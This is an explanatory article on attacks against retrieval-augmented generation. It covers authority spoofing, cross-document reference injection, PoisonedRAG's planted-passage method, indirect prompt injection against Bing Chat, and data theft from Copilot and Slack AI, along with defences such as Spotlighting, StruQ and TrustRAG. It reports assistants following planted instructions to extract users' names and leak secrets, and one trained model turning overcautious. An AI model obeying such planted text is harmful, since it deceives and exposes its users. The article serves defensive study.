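# Authority Spoofing and Cross-Document Reference Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation

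## How outside text reaches a model through retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of building question-answering software on top of a language model. The software searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, for passages relevant to a user's question and pastes them into the model's prompt with the question. A team at Facebook AI Research introduced the design in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). RAG lets a model answer from material outside its training data, such as last week's price list or a company's internal wiki.

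In retrieval-augmented generation, whoever writes a document in the corpus may also be writing part of the prompt. An attacker can pass off a document as an official source (authority spoofing) or plant several documents that refer to one another for support (cross-document reference injection). Both attacks depend on small details of the pipeline, so it helps to follow one question through it.

Suppose a shop runs an internal assistant for its staff. The corpus contains the staff wiki, archived customer support tickets and some supplier web pages. The customer service team wrote a wiki page that gives a return period of 30 days. A clerk asks the assistant, "How many days does a customer have to return a kettle?"

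### From document to prompt

Before the clerk asks anything, a program loads each document, reduces it to plain text and cuts the text into chunks, which the system indexes and retrieves separately. Chunk size is a compromise because, as Mu and colleagues note, large chunks blur the central idea of a passage for the model, while very small ones break up its meaning. LangChain, which makes software for such systems, uses chunks of 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) that overlap by 50 in its tutorial *Build a custom RAG agent with LangGraph*. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) used windows of 256 tokens to divide 609 news articles into 6,296 chunks.

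An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When the clerk's question arrives, the same model converts it too. The retriever, the component that ranks chunks, compares the question's vector with every chunk's vector, usually by cosine similarity. Written out number by number, the formula that *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) uses is

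$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{\sum_j u_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}$$

where $u_1, u_2, \dots$ are the numbers in the vector of the question *q* and $v_1, v_2, \dots$ those in the vector of the chunk *d*. The result is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Many systems scale every vector to length 1 in advance, so that the denominator disappears and only the sum on top remains.

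Real vectors are long (384 numbers in that study), but two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the clerk's question has the vector (0.6, 0.8), the page on returns has (0.8, 0.6) and a page on opening hours has (1, 0). The page on returns scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the page on opening hours scores 0.6.

The retriever keeps the *k* chunks with the highest scores. In notation close to that of Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), whose *Retrieved But Not Reliable* surveys attacks and defences in the field, the set of retrieved chunks is

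$$R(q,D)=\mathrm{Top}_k\big(\{\mathrm{sim}(q,d_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\big)$$

for a corpus *D* of *N* chunks. Some systems pass the survivors through a second model, a reranker, that compares each one with the question more closely. The language model *F* then produces the answer *y* from the question, the retrieved chunks and the developer's instructions *P*:

$$y=F\big(q,\,R(q,D),\,P\big)$$

These formulas have no term for a chunk's author, date, or accuracy. Similarity measures what a text is about, so a false page about returns can score as high as the genuine one. An attacker can push the false page's score higher still by phrasing it the way a clerk would phrase the question.

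In LangChain's tutorial, the model itself decides whether to search. A separate model call grades the retrieved chunks, and if they look irrelevant, the program rewrites the question and lets the model try again. The rejected chunks stay in the conversation while the model writes its next query, so their text has some influence over which documents the model retrieves next. This is a simple case of agentic retrieval, in which the model chooses further searches based on what it has already read.

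### How the author drops out

A loader normally has a record of where it got a document, but later steps can lose that information. Banerjee and colleagues observe that chunking typically discards the author, the date and the place of a passage within its document. In LangChain's tutorial, the loader stores each page's web address in a metadata field beside the text, but the search tool outputs only the text of the matching chunks. The model therefore cannot tell whether the passage on returns came from the customer service team's page or someone else's.

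Banerjee and colleagues also measured how this loss affects answers to non-adversarial questions. They took questions about research papers and reworded them so that each one identified its paper by an author's surname or a few words of the title. They then compared bare chunks with chunks accompanied by the paper's title and abstract. The added context raised scores for four of five models, and models that received whole papers did better still. With only 38 questions, the size of the gain is uncertain, but a gain is what one would expect if bare chunks no longer show which paper they came from.

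Provenance is a record of who wrote a text, where it came from and how it was changed, kept by the system rather than supplied by the text itself. *ContextNest* (2026) points out that production systems can add provenance records, access controls and version histories, but that retrieval alone provides none of them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise finds that vector databases, which store embedded chunks, often optimise for similarity of meaning and carry little metadata about trust.

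Even when the record of a chunk's source survives, it may reach the model in a form that an attacker can copy. The code in an earlier version of LangChain's guide labels each chunk's metadata "Source" and its text "Content", then joins everything into one string. A line beginning with "Source" inside a chunk's own text would look much the same to the model as a real label.

Source labels seem to affect answers even when the answers never refer to them. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a change to the supplied context raised accuracy on a set of multi-step questions by 0.049. Roughly 60% of the gain came from added source metadata and the rest from removing a distracting field, although the models made no explicit use of the source information. One hypothesis in the paper is that a credible source name makes a model less likely to abstain. On another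 set of questions, where the answers were already present in the context, the same change lowered accuracy by 0.040. An attacker has reason to forge source labels whether the effect on accuracy is positive or negative, because the labels can change answers without being mentioned in them.

### One sequence of tokens

The software combines the question, the chunks and the instructions into one input, although the formula for the answer lists them separately. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* explains that a developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role such as "system" or "user", and a template turns the list into a single sequence of tokens, with special control tokens marking where each speaker begins. The model continues that sequence as it would any other text.

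The model's input does mark roles, but those marks often don't separate the instructions from the documents. In the answering step of LangChain's tutorial, the developer's instructions, the clerk's question and the retrieved chunks would all be in one user message. The developer tells the model to treat the context as data and ignore any orders in it, and puts a pair of tags around the chunks. But the instructions and tags are ordinary text in the same message, and an attacker can write such text too. LangChain warns in a second guide that no prompt or delimiter strategy fully prevents a model from following instructions in retrieved text.

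In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs hostile input as a command. Developers can permanently prevent this with parameterised queries, because the database engine treats commands and data as distinct. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data within a prompt.

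*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) goes slightly too far in making the stronger claim that a model has no runtime mechanism for telling the two apart. Control tokens are a real signal, and developers can train a model to give them weight, though they can't guarantee that it will. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined the internal states of several models and found that they judged who was speaking more by how a text sounded than by the role its tags assigned.

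### What an attacker can do, and wants

Most research on these attacks assumes an outsider with limited powers. In *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (Zhu, 2026), the attacker can write a web page, support ticket or wiki entry that the system may retrieve, but cannot change the model, the system prompt, the retriever or the user's question. Ahmed and colleagues assume a similar attacker, who writes through legitimate channels such as product reviews and can also ask the chatbot unlimited questions. A planted document is one that such an attacker writes or alters so that the system will retrieve it.

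Papers differ in what they assume the attacker knows. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the attacker has a list of target questions and adds one document for each. In *MIRAGE* (2025), the attacker adds a single document without knowing what users will ask, which retriever or model the system uses, or what else the corpus contains. Attacks are harder to carry out under *MIRAGE*'s assumptions, and any comparison of results should account for that.

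Other studies assume the attacker has much more access. In *PIDP-Attack* (2026), the attacker can also append text to the user's question, for instance through a compromised plug-in. In *In RAG We Trust?*, the attacker rewrites passages after the system has retrieved them. Both attackers have already broken into part of the system, whereas the outsider has only used the corpus as its owner allowed.

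It is unclear how many outsiders have that much access. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists Wikipedia edits and indexed web pages as likely public entry points, and company wikis, shared documentation and imported third-party material as likely private ones. *ToxicRAG* explicitly leaves aside whether any particular deployment lets an attacker write to its corpus. For the shop, the answer depends on what the assistant indexes, which probably nobody thought of as a security decision. If it indexes support tickets, every customer who opens one can add text to the corpus.

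Mu and colleagues give two conditions that a document must meet once it is in the corpus. It must resemble the target question closely enough to enter the top *k*, and once in the prompt it must override the answer the model would otherwise have given. In the shop's case, it must also outweigh the genuine page if the retriever has found it.

An attacker may want the assistant to give a false answer or to obey a planted instruction. In a false-answer attack, the assistant tells the clerk 10 days when the correct answer is 30. Tran and colleagues call this kind of planted text misleading evidence, and PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues (2024), is an early demonstration. In an instruction attack, the assistant might reply in verse because a planted page contains an instruction to do so. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve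 it. An attack is called indirect prompt injection when the instructions reach the model through content it reads rather than through the user's request. Greshake and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2023. Corpus poisoning is the broader term for planting documents, with or without instructions in them, to change what a RAG system answers.

Attacks with these two goals exploit different weaknesses. A planted instruction works when the model treats data as a command, whereas a planted falsehood works even when the model does what its developer asked, which is to read the passages and report what they contain. A model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text could therefore still give the clerk the false answer of 10 days.

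Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's goal was met. The definition of that goal varies between papers, so a 60% rate for wrong answers and a 60% rate for obeyed commands do not describe equally vulnerable systems.

### The two attacks, in the shop

Suppose someone with no authority over returns policy can edit the staff wiki and adds a page headed "Official notice: returns", with a 10-day return period and a statement that it replaces all earlier guidance. This is **authority spoofing**, the use of text with a false claim to an official source, status or permission to make a model accept or follow it. Published work has used the term since 2026. Without including a command, the notice supplies its own version of the information that the pipeline discarded, and the model has no independent record to check it against.

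A claim of authority can also lead a model to breach its developer's policy, not just to get a fact wrong. Zhu tests whether document text that imitates a system's own labels, with phrases such as "source status: verified", leads a model to disclose a value it was instructed to withhold, even though the label gives no order.

The same person then adds a second page, a list of common questions for new staff, which gives the return period as 10 days and cites the official notice. If the retriever returns three chunks, the model may receive two from pages that agree with each other and one from the genuine page, which contradicts them. Nothing in the prompt shows that one person wrote both of the pages that agree.

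**Cross-document reference injection** covers this case and two related ones. In these attacks, planted documents vouch for one another, complete one another, or lead the model to one another. Documents complete one another in a split payload, where the parts of an attack are spread across several documents and take effect only in combination. For example, one page might put kettles in "returns class B" and another might give class B a period of 10 days. Neither page alone would mislead the clerk. Leading the model from one document to another requires agentic retrieval. A planted page might include an instruction to look up "Notice 12" for the current period. The model then searches for Notice 12 and finds a page that the clerk's own question would not have retrieved.

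Splitting a payload makes an attack harder because every part must reach the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues tested their retriever on questions that needed several facts from different news articles. The top 10 results contained at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions, but all of them for only 19%. An attacker would word the parts so that a retriever finds them together, which nobody had done with these articles, so the difficulty is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

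"Cross-document reference injection" is a descriptive name, not a settled term, for a group of attacks that share a mechanism, so a literature search for the phrase will probably miss some of them. Much of the evidence on both attacks concerns false answers rather than obeyed instructions. If two planted pages cause a model to answer wrongly that the return period is 10 days, that is good evidence that planted text can change a model's answers, but much weaker evidence that the same pages could make the model follow an instruction.

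## 2023–2024: Hostile instructions and planted passages

Early work on prompt injection mostly concerned people who typed hostile prompts into their own conversations with a model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that a stranger with no access to the user's account or conversation could also inject hostile prompts, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

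A year later, other researchers showed that planted falsehoods could work as well as planted instructions, and by the end of 2024 both had appeared in commercial workplace assistants. The models in these early experiments, such as GPT-4, PaLM 2 and LLaMA-2, are now several generations old. Later sections give results for newer models.

### Instructions on a web page

Greshake and colleagues tested two commercial products and a mock chat application. The products were Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search assistant, and GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool built on OpenAI's Codex model. The mock application ran on GPT-4 or an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and had tools for searching, opening web addresses, handling email and storing notes. Its tools returned only material the researchers had prepared, so nothing reached a real inbox or website.

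To avoid planting hostile text on the public web, the researchers tested Bing Chat through a feature of Microsoft's Edge browser that lets the assistant read whatever page the user has open. They hid instructions in a page's code, where a visitor would not see them. According to the demonstration page *Turning Bing Chat into a Data Pirate*, the attack worked if the user chatted with the assistant while the page was open, even without asking about the page.

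In one test, the hidden text directed Bing Chat to find out the user's real name but left the model to work out the conversation. A researcher posing as a journalist asked about the next day's weather. The assistant answered, asked about his plans and then his job, and eventually offered him a link with his name scrambled inside it. Anyone who controlled the linked site could have read the name when he clicked.

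Other hidden instructions made Bing Chat offer a fake gift card to collect login details, summarise search results wrongly, deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, or take so long over background tasks that it often timed out. Another was to use nothing from the *New York Times*. When the researchers questioned this, Bing Chat searched for evidence against the newspaper and cited an article about the loss of its Twitter verification badge as proof that the paper had lost credibility. The planted text therefore influenced Bing Chat's later searches as well as its answers.

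At the time, Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's restrictions), but it did not react when similar text arrived through a web page.

The mock application allowed more drastic tests. A planted email made the model forward its instructions to everyone in the user's address book, which could spread them to other people's assistants. In another test, the model saved part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, the user asked it to read the notes, and it fell under the attacker's control again. GitHub Copilot was harder to manipulate. Instructions in a code package could affect its suggestions, but the effect weakened considerably in larger programs.

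One demonstration was a direct precursor of cross-document reference injection. The user of the mock application asked about Einstein, and the search tool returned a copy of a Wikipedia page with a short hidden comment. The comment contained an instruction to search for a particular keyword, and that search returned a second planted text with the main instructions. Splitting the attack this way helps the attacker because only the short comment has to go unnoticed in a page that people read. The second text can be as long and blatant as the attacker likes, since the user never asked for it and is unlikely to see it.

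These demonstrations show that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would happen. Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates, which they considered difficult in open-ended conversations, but they report that their prompts often worked on the first attempt. Vice reported at the time that the researchers were unsure whether the attack would work as well on models trained with human feedback, a method that rewards answers people prefer. In their revised paper, GPT-4, which had such training, followed the planted instructions.

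The tests also skipped retrieval. Bing Chat received the hostile page from the browser, and the mock search tool returned prepared results. In a real corpus, a planted document has to compete with millions of others for a place in the prompt.

### Two conditions for a planted passage

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) starts from that competition. Zou and colleagues posted the first version in February 2024, and the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few texts to the corpus so that the system gives that answer when asked the question. The planted texts contain no instructions.

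Suppose the attacker has *M* target questions $q_1,\dots,q_M$ and wants the answers $a_1,\dots,a_M$. In the notation used earlier for retrieval and answering, with *G* for the set of planted texts, the attacker tries to maximise

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[F\big(q_i,\,R(q_i,\,D\cup G),\,P\big)=a_i\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate. Solving this directly is hard, partly because the attacker usually can't see inside the model. Zou and colleagues instead derived two conditions that each planted text should meet.

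- **Retrieval condition:** the text must be among the *k* chunks that the retriever returns for the question.
- **Generation condition:** the model must give the false answer when the text is its only context.

The generation condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because it tests the planted text without the genuine page. Zou and colleagues reason that a text that produces the attacker's chosen answer on its own is also more likely to do so alongside other texts, but it may not always.

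The two conditions can pull in different directions. A text that merely repeats the question would be easy to retrieve, but it would contain no answer. A short false statement might persuade the model but score too low to reach it. Zou and colleagues therefore build each text from two parts,

$$T=S\oplus I$$

where $\oplus$ means that one part follows the other. *I* carries the false information and *S* gets the text retrieved.

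The attacker writes *I* first. In the experiments, GPT-4 drafted a passage of about 30 words supporting the false answer, and the researchers checked whether a model given only this passage would repeat the answer. If it did not, GPT-4 tried again. GPT-4 needed between one and three attempts on average.

The choice of *S* depends on what the attacker knows about the retriever. In what the paper calls the black-box setting, the attacker knows nothing about it and simply uses the question itself, since no text resembles a question more closely than the question does. For the shop assistant, the planted text would begin "How many days does a customer have to return a kettle?" and continue with a sentence or two about a 10-day limit. In the white-box setting, the attacker has a copy of the retriever, which is realistic when a system uses a public one. The attacker can then start from the question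 and swap words to raise the similarity score further:

$$S=\arg\max_{S'}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(q,\,S'\oplus I\big)$$

The black-box attacker needs to know at least roughly how users will phrase the question, but does not need to read the corpus or query the system's model.

### How often it worked

Zou and colleagues used three public question-answering datasets. Natural Questions (2,681,468 texts) and HotpotQA (5,233,329 texts) draw on Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO (8,841,823 texts) draws on the web. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each dataset. For each question, they planted five texts, which is about two per million genuine texts in Natural Questions. The retriever returned five texts, and they counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply.

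With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the targets from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Without an attack, the same system answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly. Across all eight models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, black-box success ranged from 88% to 99%. Knowledge of the retriever added little, with white-box rates of at least 90% except for a LLaMA-2 model's 74% on MS-MARCO.

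These figures could be inflated because they include any reply that contains the false answer, and a model might mention that answer only to reject it. The researchers read the replies from five models on Natural Questions and found similar rates. For GPT-4 in the black-box setting, the rate was 92% when they read the replies, down from 97%.

They also planted simpler texts for comparison, which shows what each part contributes. These are the results for Natural Questions with PaLM 2, again with five planted texts and five retrieved:

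| Planted text | Share of retrieved texts that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer, with the question in it | 73% | 62% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

Much of the false passage's apparent advantage over the instruction in the table comes from retrieval. On HotpotQA, where the retriever found nearly all the planted texts of both kinds, the instruction succeeded 93% of the time and the two-part text 99%. The false passage succeeded every time on that dataset without help from the question. The instruction was also a single plain template, so a more carefully written one might have done better.

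Zou and colleagues then tried more elaborate systems. Self-RAG trains a model to use retrieved text only when needed and to review its own answers, while CRAG grades the retrieved texts for quality, much as LangChain's tutorial does. Attacks on these systems succeeded 70% to 87% of the time. These checks mainly test for relevance, and the planted texts were highly relevant. Black-box success rates were still 94% or higher against a chatbot with a larger corpus of about 21 million Wikipedia passages.

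The attack was less effective against an agent that searched in several steps, with success rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets. Some of the drop is probably because an agent writes its own search queries, so a planted text that begins with the user's exact question may no longer be the closest match.

When the researchers asked 1,000 unrelated questions, black-box texts appeared in the results for 0.3% of them and changed no answers, so an operator who checked the system with a sample of ordinary questions would be unlikely to find the attack.

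### Several passages against one

In the main experiments, the attacker planted five texts and the retriever returned five, nearly all of them planted, so the genuine passage was often missing from the prompt. If someone did this to the shop's wiki, the model might never receive the customer service page and would then report the only return period in its prompt. The headline success rates are therefore mostly evidence that planted texts can push genuine ones out of the prompt.

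Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted, to test the attack when genuine texts were also present. The attack succeeded more often as the number of planted texts rose, and its success rate was very high once more than three of the five were planted. When only a few were planted, the model could still answer some questions from the genuine texts.

It makes sense for a model to give weight to agreement, because agreement between independent sources is good evidence. Suppose the return period is either 10 or 30 days, both equally likely at first, and each page is right 80% of the time. If four independent pages give 10 days and one gives 30, the odds in favour of 10 are

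$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.2}\right)^{4}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}=64$$

to 1. But if one person wrote all four pages, they are worth no more than a single page, and the odds are even. A language model need not do this calculation to make the same mistake, since the prompt does not show that the four pages share an author.

The developer's instructions did not help. Those in the appendix to *PoisonedRAG* (2024) tell the model to give a short answer based on the retrieved contexts, or "I don't know" if they contain no answer, but include no guidance for contexts that disagree.

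One possible remedy is to retrieve more texts, so that the planted ones become a minority. Zou and colleagues kept five planted texts per question and raised the number of retrieved texts to 50. The attack's success rate fell, but on HotpotQA it was still 41% in the black-box setting and 43% in the white-box setting, even though about nine in ten retrieved texts were genuine. It rose again when the attacker planted more texts. Longer prompts also take more computation to process.

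Since a simple majority vote among all 50 texts can't explain that result, it is more likely that most of the genuine texts were about the right subject but did not answer the question. Of fifty texts from a shop's wiki, only one might give the return period, while the others cover opening hours, delivery charges and kettle descriptions. Five planted texts would then outnumber the genuine answer five to one, however many texts without the answer the retriever added. A false answer is therefore probably easiest to plant where the corpus covers a fact only once, as company wikis often do.

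The researchers also tested several filters, discussed in the next section, and found none sufficient. Two 2025 papers, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and *One Shot Dominance* by Chang, Li and colleagues, describe later attacks that need only one text.

### Workplace assistants

PoisonedRAG's experiments added texts directly to research datasets. Two disclosures in August 2024 concerned products that companies were already using and that any employee could add text to during normal work.

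*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studied Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers questions using a company's own files. The attacker is an employee who can share a document with colleagues but cannot alter theirs. The name refers to the "confused deputy", an old computer security problem in which someone who lacks permission to do something tricks a more privileged program into doing it.

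They illustrate the attack with an invented company. A sales manager writes a report that shows rising jacket sales and recommends expansion. A saleswoman who wants to undermine the business shares a false report in which sales have collapsed. When the sales director asks Copilot about jacket sales, it presents both reports, names their authors and links to each. The director can see that they conflict and would probably ask who was right, so the attack fails.

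A false statement alone was not enough here. Unlike in PoisonedRAG, the model received one false document and one genuine one, and its answer showed who had written each.

The attack worked when the planted document also contained a sentence claiming precedence over other documents. Copilot then left out the genuine report, although the attacker had no permission to change or even read the victim's other files. This is an early case of authority spoofing, because the sentence was worded as a claim about the document's status but acted as an instruction about which sources to use. Copilot does not seem to have checked whether the document's author had any right to make that claim.

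RoyChowdhury and colleagues found two more problems that make such an attack hard to trace. Other planted strings stopped Copilot from citing its sources, so the reader could not check where an answer came from. In what the researchers call a phantom document attack, a document could continue to affect answers after it was deleted, so an investigator who searched the company's drive would not find it.

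The Slack case involved stealing information rather than producing a false answer. Slack is a workplace messaging service, and its Slack AI feature answers questions from the messages a user is allowed to see. These include messages in the user's private channels and in every public channel in the workspace, even those the user has never joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* showed how a member of the workspace could use this to obtain secrets from channels they could not access.

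The attacker creates a public channel with no other members and posts a message containing instructions for the model. Later, a colleague asks Slack AI for a password-like key stored in a private channel. The retriever places the private message with the key and the attacker's message in one prompt because both concern the same subject. The model follows the planted instructions and produces a link that is disguised as a request to log in again and contains the key in its web address. If the colleague clicks the link, the key goes to the attacker's server. The attacker never sees the private channel and does not need to know the key.

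Slack's access controls worked as designed, because the colleague was entitled to read both messages. The problem arose when the software put them in the same prompt. Access controls limit which texts a user can see, but they do not stop one of those texts from directing what the model does with another. Like a split payload, this attack relies on RAG letting documents by different authors interact in a shared prompt, although only one of the two messages was planted.

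Users could not rely on Slack AI's citations to detect the attack. In the first demonstration, Slack AI cited the private message as its source and omitted the attacker's message, which also did not appear on the first page of search results. In the second, the planted message produced a phishing link, and the citation pointed to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were inconsistent.

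PromptArmor reported the problem to Slack on 14 August 2024, the day Slack AI began to draw on uploaded files as well as messages. PromptArmor had already finished its tests, but warned that an instruction planted in a PDF would probably work too. The attacker would then not need an account, only an employee willing to upload the file. Slack replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient and that members were meant to be able to search public channels. The second point was true but did not address the planted instructions. PromptArmor then published its findings, and Slack announced a patch one day later, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

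## 2024–2025: Marking, filtering and voting

By 2024, defenders had to deal with both planted instructions and planted falsehoods. Researchers proposed three families of defence. Marking and training are meant to stop a model from obeying retrieved text. Filtering removes suspicious passages before the model reads them. Voting has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. Each family relies on an assumption about how attackers will behave, and a study in October 2025 found that some of the defences performed badly when that assumption failed.

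### Marking retrieved text

The shop's developer could add a line to the prompt telling the model to ignore any instructions in documents. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, found that such a warning had almost no effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their own method, Spotlighting, changes the retrieved text so that it looks different from the rest of the prompt, and tells the model what the change means. They tested three versions:

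- **Delimiting** puts a marker before and after the document.
- **Datamarking** puts a marker between all the words, so that the genuine page might read "Customers^have^30^days^to^return^a^kettle".
- **Encoding** rewrites the whole document in a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

The researchers generated 1,000 documents, each with an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the model did so, and not if its summary merely mentioned the instruction. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, about 60% of the attacks succeeded. Delimiters cut that rate roughly in half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding reduced it to zero. On question answering, which is closer to what a RAG system does, 8% of attacks on the same model still succeeded with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

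Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests, but encoding lowered them considerably because the model made mistakes when it decoded the text. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for stronger models, such as GPT-4.

They also considered an attacker who has a copy of the system prompt. Such an attacker can defeat delimiting by copying the closing marker, so the researchers advise against using it at all. For datamarking, they suggest a new random marker for every request. The probability of guessing a marker of *m* characters drawn from a set of *N* is $1/N^m$, or about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30.

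Encoding can backfire if the code is badly chosen. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. If a defence used ROT13, an attacker could write an instruction in ROT13 and the defence would turn it back into plain English.

It isn't clear why Spotlighting works. Hines and colleagues suggest that it makes the boundary between instructions and documents clearer to the model, but say they don't fully understand the effect. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which tested the defence on Google's Gemini with a marker every eight characters, attributes the protection mainly to the markers breaking up the tokens of the planted command, which made the model less likely to read it as a command. If so, the markers work more by disrupting the attack's text than by showing the model where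 it came from, and the protection may vary with the language of the attack.

### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) both trains the model and changes its input. The developer supplies the instructions and the data separately. A program joins the two with reserved tokens and deletes anything in the data that imitates those tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one forged marker can join the two halves of another.

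The researchers then fine-tuned a model on this format. Half the training examples were ordinary. In most of the others, they added a second instruction to the data. They sometimes put a forged answer and forged markers before it, to make it look as if the original task had finished and a new one had begun. The correct response always followed the developer's instruction and ignored the added one.

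When the attacker forged an answer using the system's real markers, undefended Llama-7B followed the planted instruction 96% of the time. With StruQ, that fell to zero, and no hand-written attack succeeded more than 2% of the time on either model tested. StruQ had little effect on output quality. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Llama's output to a reference model's 67.2% of the time without StruQ and 67.6% with it. For Mistral-7B, the figure fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

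StruQ did much less well against automated attacks that search for effective wording. One of these has a second language model propose injections. StruQ cut its success rate from 97% to 9% on Llama, but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. Another attack uses the target model's gradients to choose each token, which requires a copy of the model. It still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama. Chen and colleagues think this is because these attacks fit the injection to the developer's particular task, whereas StruQ's training examples did not.

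In OpenAI's version, *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) ranked the developer's system message highest, then the user's message, then search results and other tool outputs. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. To teach this, they generated training examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible ones, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to satisfy them all. For the conflicting ones, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

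The researchers simplified the rule for search results and trained the model to ignore every instruction in them. This training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on types of attack excluded from training. Only describing the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well. The trained model also became somewhat overcautious. On two tests of harmless requests that resemble attacks, it refused or ignored more requests than before.

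Spotlighting, StruQ and the instruction hierarchy can all help when a planted page tells the assistant to reply in verse. They do very little about a planted page that only gives the return period as 10 days, because it comes from the same corpus as the genuine page and is marked the same way. A finer hierarchy might rank the customer service team's page above a customer's support ticket, but *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no earlier published recipe had gone beyond three or four levels. The software would also need a reliable record of who wrote each page. Later work on forged labels extends the separation to the system's own source labels, an approach called channel separation.

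### Looking for odd passages

A filter can remove a false page as well as a hostile instruction, provided that the page looks unusual in some way. One common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. For a text of *n* tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Strings that an optimiser assembles token by token often read as gibberish and have very high perplexity. But GPT-4 wrote the false passages in PoisonedRAG, and they read like ordinary prose. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustRAG* that the perplexities of genuine and planted texts overlapped considerably, contrary to an earlier claim that they differed markedly. A threshold low enough to catch most planted texts would therefore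 also remove many genuine ones.

PoisonedRAG had tested two other simple defences. One was to paraphrase the user's question before the search, so that a planted text that opens with the user's exact words loses some of its advantage. The loss is small because embedding models are built to match texts with the same meaning, even when the wording differs. The other was to delete duplicates, which catches exact copies, but an attacker can have a language model write each planted text afresh.

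TrustRAG looks for texts that are suspiciously similar but not identical. If one model writes five passages to support the same false answer to the same question, their vectors will probably lie closer together than those of genuine passages. TrustRAG uses K-means clustering to sort the retrieved texts into two groups by their vectors, and removes a group whose members are too alike. To avoid discarding genuine texts grouped with a single planted one, it also uses ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) also assumes that planted texts share phrasing and form tight clusters.

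In TrustRAG's second stage, the model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the remaining texts, discards material that conflicts or seems irrelevant, and decides which source to trust. Zhou and colleagues tested both stages with Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, with PoisonedRAG as the attack. The table gives the share of questions for which the model produced the attacker's answer:

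| Planted texts among the five retrieved | No defence | Similarity filter only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

The filter works well against groups of planted texts but poorly against a single one, because it has no similar texts beside it. Zhou and colleagues designed the filter this way and left single texts to the second stage.

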